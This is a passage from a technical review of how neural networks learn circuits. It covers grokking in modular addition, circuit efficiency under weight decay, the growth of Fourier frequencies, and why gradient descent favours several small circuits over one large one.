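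Later experiments showed that one network can contain both a memorising and a generalising solution. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2024) trained networks on modular arithmetic after corrupting some of the answers. A network could memorise the wrong answers and still get every unseen example right, using different neurons for each. Pruning the memorising neurons lowered its accuracy on the corrupted examples and raised it on the others. A general circuit can therefore work alongside the memorised answers and later take over from them, which is closer to the pruning the objector described than to Pope's mergers.

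### Efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues built a theory on this kind of competition in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). In their theory, the general circuit grows alongside the memorising circuits, but more slowly, whereas in Shah's earlier account it had to turn up by random wandering.

The theory depends on the parameter norm ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters. With weight decay, training minimises

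L(θ) = L_data(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where α sets the strength of the decay. A network that already gets every training example right can lower L_data further by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. This usually takes larger parameters, and weight decay pulls them back. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

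Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising ones but slower to learn. The researchers checked this in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two fixed tables of answers, one general and one memorised. Test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables were learned at the same speed.

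Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of data, because memorising circuits have to store every new example, while a general circuit already gets it right. Varma and colleagues confirmed that, as the dataset grows, networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, need a larger norm to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit did not. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size.

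This led to an untested prediction that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. The researchers called this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on only a subset. Test accuracy collapsed below a certain subset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. Pope's argument does not imply such a threshold. The general circuit still handles every example in the smaller set, and each lookup still handles only one, so training should continue to favour the general circuit.

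Near the critical size, the two kinds of circuit should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six showed "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling test accuracy (83 per cent in one example). Many others paused at one or more plateaus before generalising fully. The researchers speculate that at each step up, training had strengthened a new general circuit that was more efficient than the last but slower to learn.

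Efficiency also affects whether weight decay leaves one circuit or several. In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit needs a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ) to produce a logit of size w. Suppose N identical circuits with separate parameters share the work equally. Their total squared norm is proportional to

N × (w/N)^(2/κ) = N^(1 − 2/κ) × w^(2/κ).

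With two layers, the total weight-decay penalty does not depend on N, the number of circuits. With three, the penalty for eight circuits is twice the penalty for one. In deeper networks, weight decay should therefore concentrate the computation in a single circuit if the circuits are interchangeable. Varma and colleagues likewise prove that their simulated network can end with a mixture of circuits or with only the more efficient one, depending on κ. However, the circuits that add numbers are not interchangeable.

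### What the general circuit contains

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a grokked network adds. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at a few different frequencies, and adds the angles, as Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, summarise it. At frequency k, the number x becomes the angle 2πkx/p. To add a and b, the network gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to

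Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the frequencies it has learned. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

For addition modulo 23, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.963, a margin of only 0.037. Which wrong answers come close depends on the frequency. At k = 1 they are the right answer's neighbours, and at k = 5 they are nine places away. No wrong answer scores close to 1 at both frequencies, so using both raises the smallest margin to 0.83. The next table shows how this affects the loss when the network multiplies each cosine by a given strength.

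| Frequencies used | Strength of each | Smallest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 3.14 |
| k = 1 | 5 | 0.19 | 1.44 |
| k = 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| k = 1 and k = 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |

A single frequency lowers the loss by itself, so the Fourier solution is a factorised solution made of several parallel circuits. Adding a second frequency helps much more than doubling the strength of the first, because each frequency lowers the scores of wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one under the other. This benefit can easily outweigh the norm that the second circuit adds. Grokking in modular addition thus replaces a very large number of small circuits with a few larger ones, which are together called the "general circuit".

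A real neuron's contribution is messier than a cosine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23 and found that each neuron had settled on one frequency. To analyse the network, they treated each neuron as squaring its input, after finding that this change left the trained network's accuracy at 100 per cent. A neuron with frequency k then contributes, in proportion,

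cos²(πk(x − y)/p) × [cos(2πk(x + y − c)/p) + noise],

where x and y are the numbers to add. The noise depends on the neuron's phase, the point at which its wave starts, and cancels when the network sums over many neurons with different phases. The factor in front does not cancel. For k = 1 and two numbers that are 11 apart, it is less than half a per cent, so the neurons with that frequency hardly contribute and the other frequencies have to settle the answer.

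He and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote. Their network used all 11 frequencies available for modulus 23 (higher ones repeat the same waves). When they compared ways of dividing a fixed number of neurons among frequencies, spreading them over all the frequencies gave the largest margin between right and wrong answers. For this task, then, several circuits make better use of the same neurons than one circuit does. Even with every frequency in use, false peaks remain at 2x and 2y, half as high as the true one.

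### Why a half-learned circuit attracts more learning

Networks often learn far fewer frequencies than they could. In one example from Dmitry Vaintrob's experiments with Nina Rimsky, a network learned five frequencies, although its embedding had room for 12. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, by Kaarel Hänni and Vaintrob, discusses why some circuits form and others do not.

In Vaintrob's explanation, a network with random parameters could form many circuits, and the pushes towards them mostly cancel. Once one circuit has partly formed, it gives the gradient a clear direction, and strengthening the circuit reduces the loss more quickly than before. Its growth speeds up until the circuit is complete and then stops. Memorising an example requires getting only about one parameter right, so a circuit that does this gets through the slow early stage almost at once, while a larger circuit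 takes much longer.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived equations that show this acceleration in modular addition. Let u and v be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's two sets of input weights, and w its strength in the output weights. While the weights are small and the phases line up,

du/dt ≈ Cvw − λu,

with matching equations for v and w, where λ is the strength of weight decay and C a constant. Each frequency grows almost independently of the others. If all three strengths equal s, then ds/dt ≈ Cs² − λs, which is positive only when s is greater than λ/C. A frequency that starts above this threshold grows faster and faster, while one that starts below it shrinks away. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew each had one dominant frequency. He and colleagues similarly found that the winning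 frequency in a neuron tends to be the one with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned phases. Random starting weights can therefore decide which frequencies a network learns.

Vaintrob himself noticed a gap in the account. Early in training, gradient descent pushes up the logits of all the right answers about equally, so memorising circuits hardly compete with one another. A network trained on squared error doesn't start learning its lookups slowly either, because the answers furthest from correct get the strongest push. Hänni replied that the lack of competition has a more general cause. A network with more parameters than training examples can move towards all the lookups at once with little conflict.

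The same difficulty then arose for frequencies. They had to compete for limited space in Vaintrob's own networks, but Nanda's original network had room for all of them. Vaintrob had also seen the same selective growth in networks with enough room. He suggested that regularisation limits how many frequencies a network can learn fully, and that a half-learned frequency is much less than half as useful as a fully learned one. He then realised that this was close to assuming what he wanted to explain, and withdrew the claim that sudden learning was obvious.

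The table suggests a partial answer. Two ideal frequencies already reduce the loss from 3.14 to 0.07, and gradients shrink along with the remaining errors. In Wang and colleagues' equation, C would fall and the threshold λ/C would rise, so frequencies that were slow to start would die out even if the network had room for them. The number of circuits would then depend on how quickly the first few formed and the strength of the weight decay, as well as on the task.

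### Weight decay, step size and the optimiser

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is that it relies on weight decay, because grokking can happen without it. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in some other way. Vaintrob called the need for weight decay a myth. His well-designed networks often generalised suddenly without it, and it made things worse in some designs with frozen layers. But he uses "grokking" for any sudden improvement on unseen examples, and in most of his networks this improvement came before training accuracy had reached 50 per cent. His results are therefore weaker evidence about the long delay that Power and colleagues reported, although he cites two other groups who saw that delay without weight decay.

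Vaintrob thought that small starting weights could replace weight decay. He drew the idea from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023), which identified the size of the weights as a cause of grokking. Small starting weights are not always enough, however. Wang and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with 10 per cent of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a network fitted all its training data, including the random labels, and got every test example wrong. With weight decay of 0.0001, it still memorised the random labels but got almost all the test examples right. At 0.0005 it did not memorise the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn at all.

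*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites a fit by Kataria to 384 configurations of networks learning modular arithmetic, in which the delay was proportional to η^(−0.50) and λ^(−0.64), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. If weight decay alone moved the parameters after memorisation, the delay would be proportional to 1/(ηλ). In the fit, stronger weight decay therefore shortens the delay, but by less than it would if weight decay acted alone.

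The optimiser and learning rate also affect whether and when a network generalises. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that Adam generalised much better than SGD, and that a high learning rate worked much better than a low one, even when they trained for longer to compensate. With small steps, the networks were more likely to get stuck in a memorising solution. Vaintrob's preferred explanation is that large steps move a network out of narrow regions, where a step that helps one memorised example spoils another, but leave it in the wider regions around general solutions. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW, the version of Adam most common in this research, on seven tasks, most of them modular arithmetic. They found that networks grokked significantly sooner with Muon. Bayesian learning has no step size or optimiser, so it cannot account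 for these differences.

### Slow relaxation and the size of the final circuit

The metal-grain objection relies on the assumption that a network has to cross a barrier to leave its memorised solution. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for this barrier in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, which compares training to the cooling of a liquid. A liquid that cools very quickly can become a glass, in which the atoms freeze in a disordered arrangement and then move slowly towards a more stable one. Training loss corresponds to energy, and memorising corresponds to the fast cooling.

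Zhang and colleagues used a sampling method from physics to estimate the parameter volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, for a one-layer transformer doing arithmetic modulo 67. On the two tasks the network could grok, x + y and x² + y, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised. They found no low-volume region between memorising and generalising networks. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, which the network could not learn by gradient descent, the largest volume belonged to networks that did not generalise either.

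In this account, general circuits are favoured because they leave more parameters free. The researchers argue that this volume measures efficiency better than the norm does. Their optimiser, which is designed to explore high-volume regions, reached general solutions in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, even though the norm grew to about 175. In an earlier experiment, they largely eliminated grokking by fixing the norm at 30.

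The missing barrier does not fully answer the metal-grain objection, because the map groups networks only by loss and accuracy. Averaging over all networks with the same loss and accuracy could hide barriers around a particular memorised solution. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore followed individual networks. The distance the parameters moved in 20 epochs (passes through the training data) fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 by epoch 100, and eventually to 0.0001. After memorisation, slightly perturbed copies of a network stayed close together and followed nearly straight paths.

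Chan and colleagues then randomly swapped pairs of parameters within each layer whenever the path became too straight, rejecting any swaps that raised the loss above its starting value. The networks generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. A memorising network can stay where it is for a long time, as the objector said, but small gradients seem able to keep it there even without a loss barrier.

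None of these measurements counts the circuits in the final network. He et al. examined what changes inside each neuron during grokking. In their network, several frequencies grew at once in each neuron during memorisation. Weight decay then removed all but the strongest frequency in each neuron, though the network as a whole kept many. The memorised solution was already a rough version of the Fourier one, which complicates the picture of lookups giving way to a general circuit.

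Whether a network concentrates its computation in fewer neurons depends on the learning rule. Sager and colleagues measured how evenly the work of adding modulo 31 was spread across a layer of 256 neurons. With standard training, the work was spread almost perfectly evenly when the network first fitted its training data, but by the time it generalised, the layer was effectively using only about 154 neurons. Weight decay had shrunk the weights of neurons that received small gradients. The researchers then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a gradient of the same size. The network learned the same Fourier algorithm but spread it over the equivalent of 254 neurons, and its test accuracy was 97.6 per cent instead of 99.8.

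They could also switch between the two methods after grokking, and the network spread its computation across more neurons or concentrated it in fewer while test accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. A network can therefore learn to generalise without its circuit shrinking. The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle.

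## Why two small circuits are easier to find than one large one (2023)

Grokking experiments show how one kind of circuit takes over from another once a network contains both, but they reveal less about which circuits gradient descent finds in the first place. In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky argue that SGD works like a greedy search. At each stage it makes whichever improvement is easiest to find, keeps it and builds on it. Trained networks should therefore tend to be combinations of shallow circuits and rules of thumb, even when a simpler algorithm could do the whole task. Vaintrob and Rimsky call this tendency the low-hanging fruit prior.

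"Why two small circuits are easier to find than one large one" describes each circuit as a valley in the loss, made up of all the parameter settings that contain that circuit. In this account, gradient descent finds one valley, searches along it until it meets a second, and then searches the region where the two overlap. If a network runs short of parameters, new circuits can overwrite old ones. In small networks, and in networks that had not finished training, the large circuits mostly survived to the end.

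### Equal volume, unequal search

If each parameter a circuit needs is right with probability p in a random network, two ten-parameter circuits together take up a fraction p^10 × p^10 = p^20 of parameter space. A single twenty-parameter circuit also takes up p^20, so volume gives no reason to expect one arrangement over the other.

A blind search could guess parameters at random but keep any circuit that lowers the loss. It would need 1/p^10 guesses on average to find the first small circuit and the same number to find the second, or 2/p^10 in total. The large circuit doesn't lower the loss until all twenty parameters are right, so finding it would take 1/p^20 guesses on average. If p is 1/2, the two small circuits take 2,048 guesses and the large one takes 1,048,576. Guessing both small circuits at once, and keeping each one as soon as it works, reduces the 2,048 to about 1,536.

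This advantage exists only because each small circuit lowers the loss on its own. If the loss fell only when both circuits worked, they would take up the same volume as before, but finding them would take 1,048,576 guesses, because getting just one right would not change the loss. If instead each correct parameter of the large circuit lowered the loss a little, finding all twenty would take only 40 guesses. The number of guesses depends mainly on how many parameters have to be right before the loss changes.

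A solution with more volume can take more guesses to find. In an example from Vaintrob and Rimsky, a single fifteen-parameter circuit reaches the same loss as the pair. With p at 1/2, the single circuit has 32 times the volume of the pair, but finding it takes 32,768 guesses, 16 times as many as finding the pair.

Gradient descent is not a blind search. It follows the slope of the loss, so it can improve a parameter gradually instead of waiting for a lucky guess. How much this helps depends on how the parameters work together. Suppose a circuit's effect is the product of its k parameters, the loss falls in proportion to that effect, and every parameter starts at 1/2 and has to reach 1. The slope for each parameter is the product of all the others. If s is their common value, then in suitable units of time

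ds/dt = s^(k−1), and s reaches 1 after (2^(k−2) − 1)/(k − 2).

This comes to about 32 for ten parameters and about 14,564 for twenty. Two ten-parameter circuits can grow at the same time, so the pair also takes about 32, and the large circuit takes about 460 times as long. If the effect were the sum of the parameters instead of their product, all twenty would grow steadily from the start and the large circuit would take no longer than the small ones. Vaintrob and Rimsky therefore warn that how easily a circuit is learned depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as on its number of parameters.

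### Needing both circuits, or only one

The same tie appears in singular learning theory, where the learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the allowed loss shrinks. Sato and Watanabe (2019), in *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity*, list the rules for combining these coefficients. If a network needs two circuits with separate parameters w₁ and w₂, its loss is a sum, and the coefficients add:

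L = L₁(w₁) + L₂(w₂), so λ = λ₁ + λ₂.

Each ordinary parameter contributes one half, so two ten-parameter circuits have 5 + 5 = 10. A single twenty-parameter circuit also has 10.

If either circuit is enough, the loss behaves like a product, because it vanishes when either factor does. The smaller coefficient then decides:

L = L₁(w₁) × L₂(w₂), so λ = min(λ₁, λ₂).

For two ten-parameter circuits this gives 5, the same as for one of them alone.

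*Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) gives an example of this kind from exam statistics. In its model, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. For one candidate with ability zero and even odds of answering correctly, the model fits perfectly if either a or b is zero, and the loss behaves like a²b² near those values. The model's learning coefficient is 1/2, the same as it would be for a alone. With M such questions, the coefficients add up to M/2.

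The loss a²b² has somewhat more low-loss volume than a² or b² alone, by a logarithmic factor that λ leaves out. Let a and b range from −1 to 1, and count a setting as good if its loss is at most 0.0001. Then 1 per cent of settings are good if the loss is a², 5.6 per cent if it is a²b², and 0.008 per cent if it is a² + b², which requires both parameters to be close to zero. So very few of the settings that are good for a²b² have both parameters close to zero.

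When p is 1/2, only one in 2,047 of the random networks that contain at least one of two ten-parameter circuits contains both. On a task where either circuit alone is enough, Bayesian learning would therefore almost always produce a network with just one.

### A network with two ways to read a digit

Vaintrob and Rimsky predict that if a task has two solutions of comparable complexity, a network trained by gradient descent will learn both, at least in part. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They combined each digit with a 4×4 pattern that had the same label, so a network could classify the image by recognising the digit or by memorising the patterns. They designed the two tasks to need a similar number of effective parameters, on the order of 100 each.

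The network learned the digit circuit and the pattern circuit at comparable rates, and the digit circuit seemed the more stable of the two. Vaintrob and Rimsky then looked for directions in parameter space that would preserve one circuit while disabling the other. When they moved the network in the direction that preserved the digit circuit, that circuit's loss hardly changed and the pattern circuit's loss became high. The combined network's loss also rose, but stayed at about a tenth of the pattern circuit's. This rise surprised them, because they had expected to find a direction that removed one of the redundant circuits without increasing the combined loss.

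They explain the result with a small calculation. Suppose each circuit is certain of the answer for 90 per cent of images and guesses among the ten labels for the other 10 per cent. Its accuracy is 91 per cent, since one guess in ten is right. A guess gives the right label a probability of 1/10, which costs ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so the average loss of one circuit is

0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23.

The network adds the two circuits' logits. A circuit that is guessing gives every label the same logit, so it does not interfere with one that knows the answer. If the images that are hard for one circuit are no harder than average for the other, both circuits have to guess on only 1 per cent of images, and the loss is

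0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 0.023.

The second circuit thus reduces the loss by a factor of ten, roughly as in the experiment. Each circuit compensated for the other's mistakes, although the two features looked redundant because they always had the same label. If the same images had been hard for both circuits, the combined loss would have stayed at 0.23, and removing either circuit would not have increased it.

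The experiment supports the prediction that networks learn separate circuits, but a preference for simple functions could also explain the result. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which the learner minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of whatever the model fails to predict. A learner should add a complex feature once it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. As the data grows, the learner should therefore move from simple shortcuts to more complex features. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

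In the toy calculation, the second circuit lowers the loss by about 0.207 per image. If it fixes 100 parameters, it adds 50 to λ, which gives a Bayesian learner a penalty of about 50 × ln n for n images. The total reduction in loss exceeds this penalty once there are about 1,800 images, and the standard MNIST training set has 60,000. A Bayesian learner should therefore learn both circuits too. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would need a third option, a single circuit that reached the same loss with fewer parameters in total.

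### Sloped canyons

The cost of removing a circuit also changed how Vaintrob and Rimsky pictured the loss. Let x measure how far the digit circuit is from working and y how far the pattern circuit is. If either circuit were enough, the loss would look like

L = x²y²,

which is zero all along both axes. Gradient descent with very small steps reduces x² and y² by equal amounts on this surface, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts at x = 1 and y = 0.8 ends at x = 0.6 and y = 0. The pattern circuit is then complete, but the digit circuit is only partly built and the gradient has vanished. Only a network that starts with x and y equal will complete both.

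In their trained network, Vaintrob and Rimsky found two canyons leading away from the minimum, one for each circuit. Inside a canyon, the loss rose in every sideways direction, but the floor sloped down towards the point where both circuits worked. A formula with roughly this shape is

L = x²y² + c(x² + y²),

where c is small. When the pattern circuit is complete, y is zero and the slope in the x direction is 2cx, so the digit circuit keeps improving. With c = 0.01, it improves about 100 times more slowly than it would if y were still 1. Training on this surface tends to fall into one canyon first and then move gradually along it, learning the circuits one after the other.

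Near the minimum, x²y² becomes negligible, so the surface is an ordinary bowl, c(x² + y²), and the canyons no longer stand out. Vaintrob and Rimsky observed this when they measured how sharply the loss curved close to their trained network. The loss curved about as sharply along directions that removed one circuit as it did along the ten most sharply curved directions, out of the 100 or so that mattered. But the directions that removed a circuit did not line up with the main directions of curvature, and they looked much like random directions with unusually high curvature.

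The slope also affects volume. The two losses multiply along a flat canyon, where λ is 1/2, but add at the bottom of a sloped one, where λ is 1. However small c is, the best solutions need both circuits, so a Bayesian learner with enough data will also favor solutions with both.

### When the first circuit blocks the second

The steepness of a canyon depends on how many mistakes the first circuit leaves uncorrected. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example pushes up the logit of its right label with strength 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already gives that label. With two classes, this strength starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the first circuit has raised q to 0.99. Examples that the first circuit handles well therefore do little to help a second one form.

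*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane that belong to two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned to use both the horizontal and the vertical position of each point. After a slight shift of the points, horizontal position alone was enough to separate the classes. Networks trained on the shifted points reached a negligible loss using only horizontal position. This left almost no gradient for learning to use vertical position, so they ignored it.

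Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found the opposite of Vaintrob and Rimsky on a similar task. They stacked an MNIST digit on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard image collection. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image revealed the label. Four large image networks used only the digits. Random photographs did not change their performance, but random digits reduced it to chance. One of the four architectures distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

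Photographs are harder to classify than digits, so that comparison falls outside Vaintrob and Rimsky's prediction, which covers only solutions of comparable complexity. But Shah and colleagues also tested features that were equally simple. For each feature, the two classes occupied five alternating bands along a line. Networks that started from different random parameters came to rely on different features, though every network had access to all of them. Any one of these features could classify every example correctly, so the first ones a network learned left little for the rest to improve. A network therefore learns both of two equally complex solutions only if the first leaves some mistakes that the second can correct.

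Networks may not learn a complicated feature even when doing so would lower the loss. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that was right 95 per cent of the time with 49 more complicated, seven-band features that were always right. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature and made mistakes on about 5 per cent of new examples. They were between 98 and 99.9 per cent accurate on their training data because they had memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. Memorising those examples was evidently easier than learning a seven-band feature. This is what a greedy search would do, and it led to a worse solution than the one available.

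A network that already relies on one feature can still learn another. When Shah and colleagues started training from networks that already relied on the seven-band features, the networks still learned a simple feature when one became available. The researchers suggest that the starting loss was slightly above zero, which would have left a small gradient for training to follow.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to learn the photographs. Yunis trained a four-layer network on the images of digits and photographs, identified the three strongest directions in each layer's weights, and trained a new network from scratch without letting it use those directions. Each further round blocked three more. The first network relied entirely on digits, and its two strongest first-layer directions detected digits. In later rounds, replacing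 the car in an image with a truck, or the reverse, caused errors on more than 70 per cent of images, which showed that the network had been capable of learning the photographs from the start. Changing the optimiser to Muon, which gives weaker directions in the weights more influence, did not have the same effect as blocking directions.

### The order in which circuits form

A greedy search should first learn whatever reduces the loss most easily. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found this kind of order in ordinary image classifiers. They edited photographs so that each pixel's range of values matched that of a different class, but a person could still recognise the original object. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the typical colours of goldfish photographs. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks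 tended to assign edited images to the class whose pixel values they matched. This tendency peaked at about 512 steps, then faded as the networks learned to use more complicated relationships between pixels.

The researchers suggest that simple statistics account for much more of the loss at the start of training, so gradient descent would work on those until it could no longer improve easily, then move on. This resembles the low-hanging fruit account, but the experiment tracks which statistics a network uses and does not identify circuits. Networks also became worse at classifying artificial images that had only the simple statistics of the real ones. Either the early circuits had changed, or newer circuits outweighed them on images that looked unnatural.

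For modular addition, Vaintrob and Rimsky could watch individual circuits form, because each frequency appears as a circle in the network's representation of the numbers. Overall, the circuits formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared together or close together in time. If each circuit came from a separate search, they should form at random, independent times. If one formed every 1,000 steps on average, for example, the next would form within 50 steps of the last only about 5 per cent of the time.

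Vaintrob and Rimsky left the pairs unexplained. They had expected several circuits to appear at once only if the canyons were flat, and took the pairs as a sign that both mechanisms might be operating. They thought the explanation would come from studying the loss around a solution at several scales, but they did not do a statistical analysis. Another possible explanation comes from the growth equations that Wang and colleagues later derived for modular addition. Under these equations, two frequencies that grow independently from similar starting strengths will finish at about the same time. Training would then resemble several searches running in parallel. One could test this by comparing the starting strengths of frequencies that formed together.

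### Simplicity, speed and depth

The low-hanging fruit prior is not strictly a prior, because whether a circuit lowers the loss depends on the training data. Vaintrob acknowledged that he and Rimsky had not worked out an explicit complexity measure that would produce it. The prior is easier to compare with others by example.

A simplicity prior favours solutions with short descriptions, which here means few fixed parameters. A depth prior favours computations that take few sequential steps. Vaintrob and Rimsky note that some researchers use "speed prior" for a measure that differs from the simplicity prior only for programs with extremely long running times, while others use it for a preference for shallow computations. The next table compares three imaginary solutions that reach the same loss, again with p = 1/2.

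| Solution | Parameters fixed | Steps in sequence | Share of volume | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel circuits of 10 parameters | 20 | 2 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
| One circuit of 15 parameters | 15 | 4 | 1 in 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Four stages of 5 parameters, each useful when added | 20 | 8 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 128 |

A simplicity prior favours the fifteen-parameter circuit, and a depth prior favours the parallel pair. A greedy search finds the four-stage solution first, although it is the deepest of the three and has no more parameter volume than the pair.

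Vaintrob and Rimsky consider their prior similar to the depth prior because both favour parallel circuits, and they expect networks to tend towards modular, parallel solutions rather than deep ones. However, they do not think this bias towards small improvements limits what networks can eventually do. Later circuits can refine the outputs of earlier ones, so they think modern networks could approach human levels of depth in stages.

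However, each stage has to lower the loss. If the first three stages in the table were useless without the fourth, a blind search would again need 1,048,576 guesses, and the fifteen-parameter circuit would be 32 times easier to find.

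## When one large circuit would win (2024–2026)

So far, the comparison of volume between a single circuit and a set of small ones has counted only the parameters that each fixes. It needs a correction, because a network can often choose which small circuits to use, and every possible choice adds to their volume. Suppose a task needs any m small circuits out of M candidates, each circuit fixes k parameters, and a random network gets each parameter right with probability p. Working sets of small circuits then take up a share of about

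C(M, m) × p^(mk),

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from M. A single circuit that fixes K parameters takes up p^K. The shares are equal when

K = mk − log C(M, m) / log(1/p),

and a single circuit smaller than this has the larger volume.

A network can use 56 different frequencies for addition modulo 113. Suppose that any five are enough, that the circuit for each fixes ten parameters and that p is 1/2. Five circuits fix 50 parameters, but there are C(56, 5) = 3,819,816 ways to choose them, which offsets about 22 of those parameters. A single circuit therefore takes up more volume only if it fixes 28 parameters or fewer. At exactly 28, it takes up one part in 268 million of parameter space, while the sets of five together take up one part in 295 million.

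This is only an illustration, since the ten parameters and the even odds are invented. Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way.

| Small circuits needed | p | Versions of the single circuit | Break-even size of the single circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular set of 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 50 |
| Any 5 of 56 | 1/2 | 1 | 28.1 |
| Any 3 of 56 | 1/2 | 1 | 15.2 |
| Any 5 of 56 | 1/10 | 1 | 43.4 |
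| Any 5 of 56 | 1/2 | 1,024 | 38.1 |

When p is 1/10, each fixed parameter reduces the volume more, so the freedom to choose makes up for fewer fixed parameters. The last row allows for copies of the single circuit. If a network could build that circuit in 1,024 ways, the circuit could fix ten more parameters and still break even. Reordering the neurons in a layer creates copies of both arrangements, so only the extra copies of one arrangement should count in its favour.

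Even where the single circuit takes up more parameter volume, training could fail to find it. The blind search described earlier would need about 268 million guesses to find a circuit of 28 parameters. If the network had room to try all 56 small circuits at once, and each lowered the loss by itself, the search would find five of them in about 95 guesses.

The calculation also gives every parameter the same tolerance, which can be badly wrong. One frequency is enough in principle to add modulo 113, but the right answer then scores only 0.0015 more than the nearest wrong answers. To give the right answer a lead of five logits, the network has to multiply the wave by about 3,200, which also multiplies any error in it. A one-frequency solution fixes fewer parameters than a five-frequency one, but each has to fall in a much narrower window. Requiring one parameter to be accurate to one part in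 a thousand shrinks the volume about as much as restricting ten parameters to half their range.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found one-frequency networks only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. They proved that the number of random frequencies a network needs for the right answer to clearly outscore every wrong one grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies for modulus 113 and eight for modulus 11,300 are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a tenth of the right answer's score.

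### Shared work, limited room and weight decay

Small circuits may repeat one another's work. Suppose that six of the ten parameters in each of five circuits build the same intermediate result. A network that builds it once fixes 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 parameters instead of 50, so the solution has more volume. This arrangement is closer to a single circuit, because deleting the shared part breaks all five. A blind search can still find it easily if the first circuit lowers the loss. The first takes 1,024 guesses, and each of the others then takes 16 instead of 1,024.

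Sharing matters most on tasks with many steps. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine a sequence of k elements of a group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as additions modulo p or rearrangements of five objects. A network with one hidden layer has to combine the whole sequence at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with k. Their formula gives 30 neurons for adding two numbers modulo 10 and 28,160 for adding ten.

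A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time and reuses the same weights, can keep a running total instead, so its width does not have to grow with the sequence. A deep network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in log₂ k layers. Marchetti and colleagues built these solutions by hand and did not prove that gradient descent finds them.

They did find partial evidence of the running-total solution in recurrent networks they trained. These networks learned one irreducible representation at a time. Irreducible representations generalize the frequencies in modular addition. Each is a set of matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements combine, and that cannot be split into sets of smaller matrices. The weights that carried the running total had separated into nearly independent blocks, one for each representation. The sequential solution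 thus consisted of several parallel circuits, each of which ran through the whole sequence.

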